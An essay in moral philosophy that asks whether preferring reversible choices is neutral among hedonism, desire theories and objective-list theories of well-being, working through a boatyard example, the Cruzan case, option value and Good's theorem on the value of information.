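# Is a Preference for Reversible Choices Neutral Among Theories of Well-Being?

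## What is a reversibility tiebreaker, and what would make it neutral?

A reversibility tiebreaker is a rule for choosing between two options when theories of what is good for people disagree about which is better. If the case for each option is equally strong, the rule favours the one that leaves room to correct a mistake. Much ordinary advice follows this rule, such as to rent before buying or to try tablets before having an operation. The rule seems neutral because a person can apparently follow it without any view of what a good life contains. Whether it is neutral depends on what the rival theories are, what exactly the rule requires, and what neutrality means.

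### Theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means. Money, for example, helps people only through what they do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* also separates well-being from moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver remains an open question. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supplied the usual division of theories into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, but Parfit's is enough to state the problem.

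Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long and how intense it is. Hedonists can agree that friendship and knowledge usually improve a life, but they hold that these things do so only by making it more pleasant or less painful.

Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains that, on the standard forms, the wanted state of affairs only has to come about, and the person need not feel satisfied when it does. The simplest version counts people's actual desires, which can be badly misinformed. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. It seems wrong to say that he would be better off eating it. An informed-desire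 theory avoids this result by counting only what a person would want if they were thinking clearly and knew all the "non-evaluative" facts. These are facts that do not themselves concern what is good or bad, such as how the pie would make the man feel.

Not every desire theorist accepts the amendment. Heathwood points out that the original theory can handle the pie by counting eating it as good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires. James Griffin's caviar example also raises a problem for informed desires. He might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but serving it to him now, before he has acquired the taste, would do him no favour. Some theorists respond by asking what his better-informed self would want his actual self to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia is stricter and holds that an informed-desire theory must still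 require the person to actually have the desire.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The lists differ, but most include pleasure. A common complaint is that these theories are elitist because they imply that something can benefit people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Hybrid versions answer this complaint by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

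Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how the theories disagree. The machine would give a person whatever experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as the experience of writing a great novel, without her ever knowing she was connected to it. If that life would be more pleasant, a hedonist must count it as better for her. A desire theorist can disagree because the person wants to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing one, and an objective-list theorist can disagree because the machine supplies no real achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against quickly treating the case as a refutation of hedonism, as many readers do. People who value real achievements for their own sake probably get more pleasure from life than people who chase pleasure directly, so hedonists can explain why the machine repels us without accepting that our repulsion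 is a guide to what is good.

Some accounts make autonomy part of well-being itself. Griffin and Connie Rosati include it on an objective list, so that living one's own life in an informed and reflective way is one of the goods. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, rejects both hedonism and desire theories and identifies well-being with authentic happiness, meaning that a person's life goes well for her if she is satisfied with it and the satisfaction is truly her own. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out two requirements for authenticity. The information requirement is that her satisfaction with the parts of life that matter to her must not rest on false beliefs. This rules out the satisfaction of a businessman who dies content, unaware that his family and colleagues only pretended to love and respect him. The autonomy requirement is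 that her satisfaction must not result from such things as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner has in mind people like the destitute beggar whose reported satisfaction comes from never having had the chance to form standards of his own. For young children and animals, who arguably cannot meet either requirement, the capacity for enjoyment and suffering is enough.

Both requirements have critics. Petersen imagines a stranger threatening a man with what turns out to be a toy gun. The man's terror rests on a false belief, so on Sumner's account it seems not to count against his well-being at the time, which is hard to accept. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins objects that the autonomy requirement deals only with the social origins of people's values and overlooks equally harmful attitudes with deep psychological roots. Accounts of this kind are still serious contenders, and they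 matter for the tiebreaker because they treat a person's own informed judgement as more than a means to her good.

### The rule and the boatyard

When theories of well-being disagree about which of two options is better for a person and are evenly balanced, a reversibility tiebreaker selects the option that someone could later correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

Suppose that Ada owns her family's boatyard and has an offer for it. She can sell now, and the sale would be final. Or she can keep the yard for a year and decide again, since the offer stands. Her days would be easier if she sold, so hedonism favours selling. But she wants to finish the boat that she began with her late husband, and she would still want to if she saw clearly how hard the year was going to be, so an informed-desire theory favours keeping the yard. An objective list that includes achievement agrees, because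 finishing the boat would be an achievement however little she enjoyed the work. (An actual-desire theory might go either way. It would have to count everything Ada now wants, including any wish to be rid of the place that owes more to a bad week than to reflection.)

This sort of disagreement is less common than the philosophers' examples suggest. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved will have a good life on every plausible theory. The theories differ in less clear-cut cases. High income, for instance, raises people's overall satisfaction with their lives more than it raises their moment-to-moment happiness. If Ada hated the yard and had no interest in the boat, no tiebreaker would be needed.

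One precise way to define an even balance uses probabilities. Let *p* be the chooser's degree of confidence in a theory, and let *d* be how much better selling is for Ada than keeping if that theory is true, with *d* negative if keeping is better. The balance is even when the products *p* × *d* sum to zero over all the theories. Suppose someone is 50% confident in hedonism and 25% confident in each of the other two theories, and judges that the options differ by ten units under each theory. The sum is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 0, so the rule applies even though two of the three theories favour keeping the yard.

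This calculation assumes that one can measure gains in pleasure and achievement on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt. It also makes ties very rare. If the buyer added a small sum that made Ada's retirement slightly more comfortable, the total would favour selling and the rule would no longer apply. On a looser reading, the balance is even when the chooser has thought the matter through and cannot say that either side has the stronger case. A small sum would not usually change that. The looser reading gives the rule practical use, but it also makes the question of neutrality more important, since a rule that decides more cases can do more to favour one theory.

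The tally compares Ada with the yard to Ada without it, as though each option were final. The chance to choose again counts only afterwards, to break the tie. A chooser who had already added option value (the expected gain from being able to choose again after learning more) to the case for keeping the yard would not have a tie to break, and counting that value again would be a mistake. The rule also doesn't apply where Ada could reverse both options or neither, so it is much narrower than a general preference for keeping one's options open.

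Ada herself may not need the rule. If she is a convinced hedonist, she can sell. The rule is for people who have to act for someone else's good without settling which theory is true, such as doctors and trustees. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI systems, which would balance hedonic, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories instead of choosing one. Whether to respect Ada's wishes and what would be best for her are separate questions, so a trustee does not settle the second by doing whatever she asks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, someone can hold a highly élitist theory of well-being and still oppose all paternalism. A trustee who leaves the decision to Ada may still have to advise her, and an adviser needs some view of what would be good for her.

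The closest thing to an official statement of the rule is in the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state, and her family wanted her artificial feeding to stop. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. The Court upheld the requirement, partly because new evidence of her wishes or an advance in medicine might later correct a wrong decision to continue treatment, whereas a wrong decision to withdraw it was "not susceptible of correction". Justice Brennan, dissenting, wrote that from the patient's point of view "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable", because no later ruling could undo the harm of the years in between.

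The case concerned life support and the burden of proof, and the judges were trying to establish what Cruzan would have wanted, not which theory of well-being is true. The Court also treated the asymmetry as more than a tiebreaker, since it allowed the state to demand much more evidence from one side than from the other. Still, the exchange shows how two people can agree on all the medical facts and disagree about which option is reversible, because they count different things as losses.

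### Two kinds of error

The rule refers to an option's "error", and a choice for Ada can go wrong in two ways.

A factual error is a mistake about what an option will bring. Ada's trustee may expect her to enjoy retirement when it would bore her, or may think the boat is nearly finished when the hull is rotten. The trustee can also make a factual error about what she would want with full information. A theoretical error is a mistake about which theory of well-being is true. The trustee may correctly predict what every one of Ada's days will be like, sell the yard because those days will be easier, and still have chosen badly for her if achievement is good for people in its own right.

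A year at the yard is a good way to expose factual errors, because Ada will find out how tired the work makes her and how far the boat has come. It is much less clear that the year could expose a theoretical error. Suppose she finishes the boat but enjoys very little of the work. The hedonist and the objective-list theorist can agree on every detail of that year and still disagree about whether it was good for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers ultimately rely on reflective judgement to arrive at hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, even where they also draw on empirical evidence. A trustee might reflect further or read a better argument during the year and change her mind about hedonism. She could also do this after a sale, but it would then be too late to act on it for Ada.

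So delay can be valuable for either kind of error. Keeping the yard may itself produce the evidence that reveals a factual error, but if the error is theoretical, it only preserves the ability to act on an insight that would have to come from somewhere else. This difference matters because the rule is meant for ties that arise from disagreement between theories, while "wait and see" usually appeals to people mostly because they might learn facts by waiting.

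Informed-desire theory defines the informed person as someone who knows all the non-evaluative facts, so she makes no factual errors about her options. But the definition doesn't require her to know which theory of well-being is true.

### The charge, and three senses of neutrality

The objection to the tiebreaker is that it prejudges the dispute between the theories. Keeping the yard gives Ada time to learn more and then choose again. If an informed-desire theory is true, what she would choose with full information largely determines what is good for her, and the delay brings her actual choice closer to that standard. If hedonism is true, her later choice is at best evidence about which life is more pleasant, and waiting for it means a year of harder days. Someone who finds it obvious that a second, better-informed choice is worth waiting for may therefore be unknowingly assuming that such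 choices determine a person's good, or that choosing for oneself is part of it.

The charge against the tiebreaker has the same form as a familiar objection in political philosophy. John Rawls proposed to derive principles of justice from an "original position", in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their idea of a good life. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, quotes Thomas Nagel's objection that this position presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, on which the best thing for each person is to pursue his own path unimpeded. Rawls did not name a favoured way of life in the procedure, but Nagel argued that its set-up was biased.

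The debate about the liberal state has produced several definitions of "neutral". In Patten's definitions, a state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. Neutrality of effects concerns how the policy affects the rival conceptions, whatever the reasons behind it. Both ideas can be applied to a rule for individual choice by replacing conceptions of the good with theories of well-being.

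The tiebreaker has neutrality of justification if one can defend it without assuming any of the rival theories. An argument for the rule passes this test if a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could each accept every premise without giving up their own theory. Three separate arguments for the rule, one from each theory, would also suffice. An argument that assumes autonomy is part of well-being would fail. An argument from a moral duty to respect people's choices would pass, because a hedonist about well-being can accept such a duty, but it would not be an argument about what is best for Ada.

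A rule has neutrality of application if people can apply its terms, such as "reversible" and "error", without assuming any one theory of well-being. Political philosophers have had less need of this idea, and it is not among the conceptions that Patten defines, but a tiebreaker needs it. The test is to give adherents of each theory the same description of a case and ask them which option someone could reverse and what would show that it had been a mistake. They will all agree that Ada cannot cancel the sale, because that is a matter of law, but they may disagree about whether she can reverse a year at the yard. The majority and the dissent in *Cruzan* differed over which mistakes could be corrected, and adherents of different theories of well-being may well differ over this too.

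Neutrality of effect requires that, over the range of cases, the rule does not favour one theory more than its rivals. The boatyard case cannot show whether the rule meets this condition, because a small change to the story reverses the verdict. As the story stands, the rule favours keeping the yard, which is what the informed-desire theory recommends. If the offer lapsed tonight and the contract let Ada buy the yard back within a year on the same terms, selling would be the reversible option, and the rule would favour the hedonist's choice. The test therefore has to cover many cases, and it requires some view of which cases are typical. If the pleasanter option were usually the irreversible one, the rule would usually go against hedonism, even if nobody had designed it to.

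A rule can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. In Patten's example, a state establishes the majority's church purely to strengthen its own authority. The justification is neutral because the legislators make no judgement about whether the religion is true, but the policy favours one religion over the others. His article also includes the reverse case, in which a constitution's framers protect all speech regardless of content because they think this will reveal the truth and maximise utility. That policy is even-handed, although the reasons for it are not neutral. Patten accepts this second kind of neutrality, and defends a neutral state by appealing to fair opportunity for self-determination, a value he does not claim is neutral. A trustee who cannot settle what is good for Ada has less freedom to argue this way. If she adopts the tiebreaker because she believes that self-determination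 is part of Ada's well-being, she has taken a position on the question she meant to leave open.

Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, regards neutrality of justification as more plausible than neutrality of effect, and reports that most prominent defenders of liberal neutrality see their own view as neutrality of justification. But Lowry also passes on Michael Pendlebury's warning that the two are harder to separate than they look. When a policy puts a group at a disadvantage, its members can reasonably find the justification less compelling, even if it does not criticise their way of life. This is a reason to consider the tiebreaker's effects even when judging its neutrality by its justification. A hedonist who accepted every premise in the argument for the tiebreaker would have good reason to re-examine those premises if the rule nearly always favoured the less pleasant option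 in practice.

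## Why might every theory of well-being accept the rule?

The most promising neutral justification of the tiebreaker starts from a simple fact about sets of options, then uses results from statistics and economics about the value of learning before choosing.

### Larger sets of options

Adding an option to a set cannot make the best member of the set worse. If a restaurant adds a pie to its menu, either the pie is better than everything else, and the best dish has improved, or it isn't, and the old best dish is still there. More formally, suppose that every option in set *A* is also in set *B*. The best option in *A* is then also in *B*, so for any measure of value *V*,

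max *V* over *B* ≥ max *V* over *A*.

*V* could measure pleasure, achievement or the fulfilment of informed desires. The proof is the same in each case because it does not depend on what *V* measures.

If Ada's trustee keeps the boatyard this year, next year she can choose between keeping it and selling it. If she sells it now, next year she can only leave it sold. So on every theory, the best option open to her next year will be at least as good if she keeps the yard. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist can each compare the options on their own scale, so they don't have to agree about which option is best or compare a unit of pleasure with a unit of achievement. Even an objective-list theorist who thinks that some goods cannot be ranked against each other, so that a set of options may have no best member, can agree that the larger set contains everything in the smaller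 one.

This argument is as neutral as an argument about well-being could be, but it establishes very little. It shows only that the larger set is at least as good as the smaller one, and a trustee who was certain that Ada should sell would see no value in being able to keep the yard next year. It is also about the best option in the set, which the trustee may not pick. And it covers only next year's choice. Selling now would give Ada two years of retirement, which no plan that begins with keeping the yard can give her. Neither set of two-year plans contains the other, so the argument cannot show that keeping the yard is the better choice today.

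The economist David Kreps studied the first of these gaps in a 1979 paper on what he called "preference for flexibility". Someone who knows that she will order soup has no reason to prefer a menu of soup and pie to a menu of soup alone. Yet people often do prefer the longer menu when they book a table in advance. Kreps considered people whose rankings of menus meet two main conditions. They never rank a menu below a shorter one that it contains. And if adding certain dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a still longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either. He proved that such a person ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes, and valued each menu by adding up, over all the tastes she might turn out to have, the value of the best dish for that taste:

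value of menu *A* = Σ over states *s* of [max over dishes *a* in *A* of *U*(*a*, *s*)].

The "states" in this formula are whatever would make different dishes best, and the theorem allows them to be theories of well-being as well as tastes. For example, selling the yard could be best if hedonism is true, and keeping it could be best if an informed-desire theory is true. A menu that contains both options is then better than either option alone. However, Kreps was describing what people prefer, and a hedonist does not think that Ada's preferences, or her trustee's, determine what is good for her. The hedonist can still use the formula as long as *U* measures pleasure in the state where hedonism is true.

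### Free information

Kreps's formula takes the best dish for each state, as though the diner will know her tastes by the time she orders. Ada's trustee will probably know only a little more next year than she does now. So the argument also needs a reason to think that a little more information helps.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied an argument in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Everyone would rather bet using a probability based on all the available evidence than one based only on the fact that a champion jockey is riding. Ayer asked why the better-informed probability is a better guide, when each correctly describes what its own evidence supports. Good answered that if an observation is free, the expected value of making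 it and then choosing is never lower than that of choosing straight away. Frank Ramsey had already proved something similar in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another early version in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with Jonny, who can reserve a beach stall for $10. If it is sunny he will make $50 from ice cream, and if it rains he will sell nothing. He thinks rain and sun are equally likely, so reserving the stall has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15, and he should reserve it. If he could first learn the weather for certain, he would reserve the stall only for a sunny day, and his expected gain would be 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20. A perfect forecast is therefore worth $5 to him, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth $2.50.

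Good's proof generalises this. Let *H* stand for the hypotheses that the chooser is unsure about, *E* for the possible results of the observation, and *u*(*a*, *H*) for the value of act *a* if *H* is true. Choosing straight away is worth

max over *a* of Σ over *H* of P(*H*) *u*(*a*, *H*).

Observing first is worth

Σ over *E* of [max over *a* of Σ over *H* of P(*H*) P(*E* | *H*) *u*(*a*, *H*)].

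The two expressions differ in the position of "max". In the first, the chooser picks one act for all results, while in the second she can pick a different act for each result. She could still pick the same act every time, so the second amount cannot be smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever no single act would be best after every result. The argument about menus applies here to policies instead of dishes, because the policies that ignore the evidence are a subset of the policies available to someone who has it.

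The proof assumes that the chooser maximises expected value and revises her probabilities in the standard way, by treating what she has learned as certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence. That helps here because a bad month at the yard or a good argument for hedonism might change a trustee's confidence without making her sure of anything.

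The observation must also be free, and making it must not change the facts that determine how well each act would turn out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem as usually stated is false because it leaves out presuppositions of this sort. If the trustee asked Ada every week whether she regretted keeping the yard, the questions might make her regret it. The philosopher Wheeler maintains that the supposed exceptions are really cases in which learning has a hidden drawback. The dispute matters little for Ada, because on either view the trustee has to check whether finding out would do any harm.

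### Irreversible choices

Good's chooser has the same acts available before and after the observation, but Ada's trustee loses an option if she sells. Two papers dealt with choices like the trustee's. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop natural land when no one could undo the development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

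Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop the land or preserve it in each of two periods. If she develops it in the first, it stays developed in the second. She doesn't yet know how the benefits of the two uses will compare in the second period, but she will know when that period begins. Write *B*₀ for the second-period benefit of preserved land and *B*₁ for that of developed land. A planner who preserves the land now can look forward to the better of the two, whichever it turns out to be, so her expected second-period benefit is E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)]. A planner who forgets that she will learn more replaces each uncertain benefit with its average, and expects only max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]). The difference is the option value:

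E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]) ≥ 0.

Suppose that developed land will certainly be worth 5 in the second period, and that preserved land will be worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both uses have an expected value of 5. But a planner who has preserved the land can keep it preserved if it turns out to be worth 10, and develop it if it turns out to be worth 0. Her expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the option value is 2.5. If she had developed the land in the first period, she would have learned the same facts but been unable to act on them.

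Planners who work with averages will therefore make irreversible choices too often, as Henry concluded. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this. A trustee who found the theories evenly balanced and tossed a coin would make the same mistake, because she would be treating next year's choice as though she had to make it today.

In the 1974 model, the planner can gain from waiting even if indifferent to risk. Economists also have an older concept of option value, which depends on a dislike of risk and can be negative. The difference matters for neutrality because a bold hedonist could reject a tiebreaker that needed a premise about how cautious people ought to be. The model also doesn't specify what the benefits are. Fisher shows that the same formula gives the value to a firm of postponing a decision to build a factory, where the benefits are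 profits.

But the result depends on learning. Fisher states that a planner who learned nothing by waiting would gain nothing from postponing the decision, and the OECD lists the opportunity to learn more as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call the original set-up "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*, because the information arrives with time whatever the planner does. This assumption fits a trustee who might come across a better argument about hedonism next year whether or not she has sold the yard. It fits less well if she expects to learn from the choice itself, since a year at the yard would teach her little about how Ada would find retirement.

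The preference for waiting also fails in some versions of the model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can break down when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. The original result covers all-or-nothing choices such as Ada's. Even in those choices, a positive option value does not always make waiting best, because the benefits of acting now may be greater. In a tie, however, the options are otherwise equal, so any positive option value is enough to decide between them.

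### Learning about value

The planner in these models is unsure about facts. She doesn't know how much people will value the forest, but she knows what would count as a benefit. Ada's trustee also has to worry about theoretical errors, and the question is whether the same reasoning applies to those errors.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that it does. They use "moral information" for anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, and they deliberately leave open whether it comes from experience, argument or intuition. Its value is the expected value of the choice a person would make with the information, minus the expected value of the choice she would make without it. Like Jonny's forecast, it has value only if it might change what she does.

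In one of their examples, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can buy malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or pay for a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, but has 1% confidence in a view on which the campaign would be worth 3.8 million years of healthy human life. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should choose the nets. If she could find out which view is true, she would have a 1% chance of learning that the campaign is better, and switching to it would gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years of healthy life to her, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through nets.

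Nobody can buy certainty about ethics, so the authors repeat the calculation for less reliable sources. Suppose she could read the philosophical literature on animals. If the majority of philosophers are right about moral questions 90% of the time, reading it would be worth about $2.3 million. If the majority are right 75% of the time, it would be worth about $300,000. At 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would still have good reason to buy the nets even if the literature favoured the hens.

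The foundation's choice starts far from a tie, so only fairly reliable evidence can change it. In a tie, even the weakest relevant evidence would decide the choice, so a source that is right 55% of the time has some value. The argument is therefore especially suitable for a tiebreaker. A trustee evenly divided between two theories has the most reason to want more evidence about them, although weak evidence will be worth very little to her and even a small disadvantage could outweigh it.

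### The boatyard in numbers

Suppose Ada's trustee has a credence, or degree of confidence, of one half in hedonism and one half in the informed-desire theory. To keep the sums short, this example leaves out objective lists and divides the future into two years. A year is worth 5 on a theory if the option it favours is in force that year, and 0 otherwise. If the trustee sells now, Ada gets 10 if hedonism is true and 0 if the desire theory is true, which averages 5. If the trustee keeps the yard for good, Ada gets 0 if hedonism is true and 10 if the desire theory is true, which also averages 5.

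Now suppose she keeps the yard for a year and then follows a correction signal, meaning whatever she will take as showing that the first choice was a mistake. Let *q* be the chance of a signal to sell if hedonism is true, in which case selling is correct, and let *f* be the chance of a signal to sell if the desire theory is true, in which case the signal is a false alarm.

If hedonism is true, the first year is worth 0 and the second is worth 5 with probability *q*, so the plan is worth 5*q*. If the desire theory is true, the first year is worth 5, and so is the second unless there is a false alarm. The plan is then worth 5 + 5(1 − *f*), or 10 − 5*f*. With a credence of one half in each theory, the expected value is

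0.5 × 5*q* + 0.5 × (10 − 5*f*) = 5 + 2.5(*q* − *f*).

So the option value is 2.5(*q* − *f*). If a "sell" signal is equally likely whichever theory is true, *q* equals *f* and waiting gains nothing. If *q* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2, the plan is worth 6.5, which is 1.5 more than either final choice. A perfect signal would raise the plan's value only to 7.5, because the first year would have passed before the signal arrived.

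| Plan | If hedonism is true | If the desire theory is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep, then obey the signal (*q* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2) | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

In the last row, the plan gives Ada 4 if hedonism is true, when she could have had 10. If the desire theory is true, the plan gives her 9, when selling would have given her nothing. A hedonist might reasonably ask why she should accept a rule that does so badly by her own standard.

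One reply is that she can think the trustee's credence in the desire theory is mistaken and still agree about what someone with that credence ought to do. Similarly, a doctor who knows what is wrong with a patient can agree that a colleague who is undecided between two diagnoses should order another test.

In the earlier version of the case, selling is the reversible option because Ada can buy the yard back. The trustee now sells first and follows the signal after a year. With the same *q* and *f*, the plan is worth 5 + 5*q* = 9 if hedonism is true and 5(1 − *f*) = 4 if the desire theory is true, so its expected value is again 6.5. The argument still works when the two theories exchange places, which is good evidence that its premises do not favour either of them. In both versions, the trustee spends the first year following the theory that favours the reversible option, and the formula does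 not depend on which theory that is.

### The common scale

These sums assume that a year of easier days, if hedonism is true, is as large a benefit as a year of fulfilled desire, if the desire theory is true. Suppose instead that each year of retirement is worth 10 if hedonism is true, and that the desire theory's figures stay the same. Selling now is then worth 10 on average, keeping for good is worth 5, and keeping and then acting on the signal is worth 8.5, so the trustee should sell.

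No fact about Ada determines which scale is right. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar problem about eating meat. Someone who used to think that human welfare matters far more than animal welfare might come to give some credence to the view that they matter equally. She could take that view to mean that animal welfare matters much more than she thought, or that human welfare matters much less. Eating a chicken might be a grave wrong on the first interpretation but only a tiny one on the second. MacAskill and colleagues think that either comparison is permissible and that the right choice can depend on which one a person uses.

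The difficulty is smaller than it looks for the tiebreaker, because the trustee has already used a common scale to establish the tie. Let *s* be her credence in a theory multiplied by the value of one year of the option it favours. If the theories are evenly balanced, *s* is the same for both, and the option value is *s*(*q* − *f*) whatever the individual credences and stakes. In the original case, *s* is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. So anyone who can say that the theories are evenly balanced in this sense has already made every comparison the argument requires.

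A trustee who uses the looser sense, and simply cannot say that either side has the stronger case, has no *s* to put into the formula. She can still use the argument about sets of options, which needs no common scale, but that argument doesn't show whether next year's wider choice makes up for what hedonism counts as a lost year. It is neutral without further assumptions, but it is too weak to justify the rule. A version strong enough to do so needs the disputed common scale. Since a hedonist has no more reason to reject that scale than a desire theorist does, the dispute casts doubt on whether the argument works, not on whether it is neutral.

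The same is true of its assumptions about rational choice. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, points out that under rivals to expected-utility theory, people need not always accept free information, and shows that the usual guarantee also fails when people are uncertain about how to make decisions. They might learn that a more pessimistic decision theory is correct, and so that all their options are worse than they had thought, without learning which option to choose. Someone who rejects expected value could therefore reject this case for the tiebreaker. But any of these views about rational choice is compatible with any theory of well-being, and neutrality of justification only requires that the argument not presuppose a theory of well-being.

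### What the case requires

The argument supports the reversible option only if waiting loses nothing that matters, the correction signal separates right choices from wrong ones, the later chooser acts on that signal, and keeping the choice open has no downside of its own. The two-year calculation assumes all four.

It assumes that delay doesn't reduce the value of the second year. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces the total benefit and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. Ada's health might fail, or the buyer might lower the offer. With the figures above, selling now would be better if the expected loss from waiting were more than 1.5, and the theories may differ on what counts as a loss.

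A "sell" signal has to be more likely when selling is right than when it is wrong, so that *q* is greater than *f*. Good's theorem does not guarantee this. His chooser works out what each result is evidence for, so she would do the opposite of a signal that was usually wrong. A trustee who simply follows the signal would not make this correction. If *q* were 0.3 and *f* were 0.6, her plan would be worth 4.25, less than a final choice made at random. A signal that only exposed factual errors would not be enough. "Sell" has to be more likely if hedonism is true, and the mathematics does not show that such a signal exists.

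Someone then has to act on the information. MacAskill and colleagues note that if Jonny is too lazy to reserve the stall whatever the forecast, the forecast is worth nothing to him, and their general formula assumes a perfectly rational person who does what she judges to be best. If the trustee would act on "sell" only half the time, and would otherwise do nothing, the option value falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If Ada would refuse to let the yard go after another year of work on the boat, keeping the yard now amounts to keeping it permanently.

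Finally, the calculation gives a year at the yard the same value whether or not the yard's future is still undecided. The argument about sets has the same limitation, because it ranks a set by its best member and gives no weight to what it is like to have the choice. If Ada would lie awake wondering whether this was her last year at the yard, or commit less to the boat because she might have to leave it, the trustee would have to subtract that loss from the option value.

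## Which choices does each theory count as reversible, and which theory wins?

In the two-year calculation, keeping the boatyard counted as the reversible option because Ada's trustee could still sell it next year. But people also call a choice reversible when they can undo its effects, or when something later makes up for them. These meanings need separate tests, because a hedonist and a desire theorist may agree that a choice is reversible in one sense but disagree about whether it is reversible in another.

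### Three meanings of "reversible"

Much of the careful work on what "reversible" means comes from environmental research and law, where treaties and statutes give special weight to irreversible damage. But in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea and found that about three-quarters did not define it.

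For choices within one person's life, three meanings of "reversible" matter. Restoration means getting back the very thing the person gave up, compensation means that something else makes up for it, and a second choice means that the person can still switch to the option they turned down. Suppose a man regrets his marriage and gets divorced. He has a second choice, since he can now live alone or marry someone else, and a happy later life might compensate him for the bad years. But he can't get those years back. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that even where divorce is easy, a marriage is irreversible in the sense that the couple will have been married for that time.

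If restoration has to be complete, no choice is reversible. In Sunstein's example, someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those hours for good. Doing nothing also causes irreversible losses. If a government delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody can use that oil when they otherwise would have. Sunstein (2010) repeats the point in *Irreversibility*, which also covers medicine and public health. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, cite Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001) when they warn against the opposite error, definitions on which nothing is irreversible because people could in principle undo the effects of any change with enough time, energy and resources.

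The tiebreaker is useless if a choice counts as reversible only when everything lost can be restored. The rule applies only when exactly one of the two options is reversible. If Ada sells the yard, she can't get it back, and if she keeps it, she can't get back the year of retirement she would have had. Neither option is reversible, so the rule can't be used to choose between them. Justice Brennan used this meaning in *Cruzan* when he counted the years of unwanted treatment as a loss that no later ruling could undo.

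Sunstein finds the same difficulty in climate policy. A government that delays cutting emissions may allow permanent damage, but one that cuts them will spend unrecoverable money on equipment and may come to rely more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. Sunstein proposes comparing how likely and how large the losses are on each side. Ada's trustee can't use this method to decide which option is reversible, because the theories disagree about how large each loss is.

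In *Irreversible loss*, the philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) also addresses the worry that the idea is empty if every process is irreversible, and defends a narrower conception meant to avoid this problem. The tiebreaker needs a narrower conception too, and either of the other two meanings would provide one.

Compensation is less demanding than restoration. Pols and Romijn borrow an example from Humphrey in which a loaf of bread might compensate someone for losing a glass of water, although it is no substitute for the water. They add that whether a thing has a substitute depends on how people value it. Anything that serves the same purpose can replace a thing valued only as a means, but even a rebuilt Eiffel Tower may not replace the original for the many people who value it for itself.

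Their definition of an irreversible change reflects this. Roughly, a change is irreversible for someone if its effects will probably last for the rest of her life, she cannot acquire the means to undo them, and they include the loss of something that she "has reason to consider" irreplaceable. Applying the last condition to Ada requires some view of what is good for her, since the theories disagree about what she has reason to consider irreplaceable. As an outsider, a trustee may also be badly placed to judge. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes losses as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, when what people can do is not enough, or when outsiders can never know whether it is enough.

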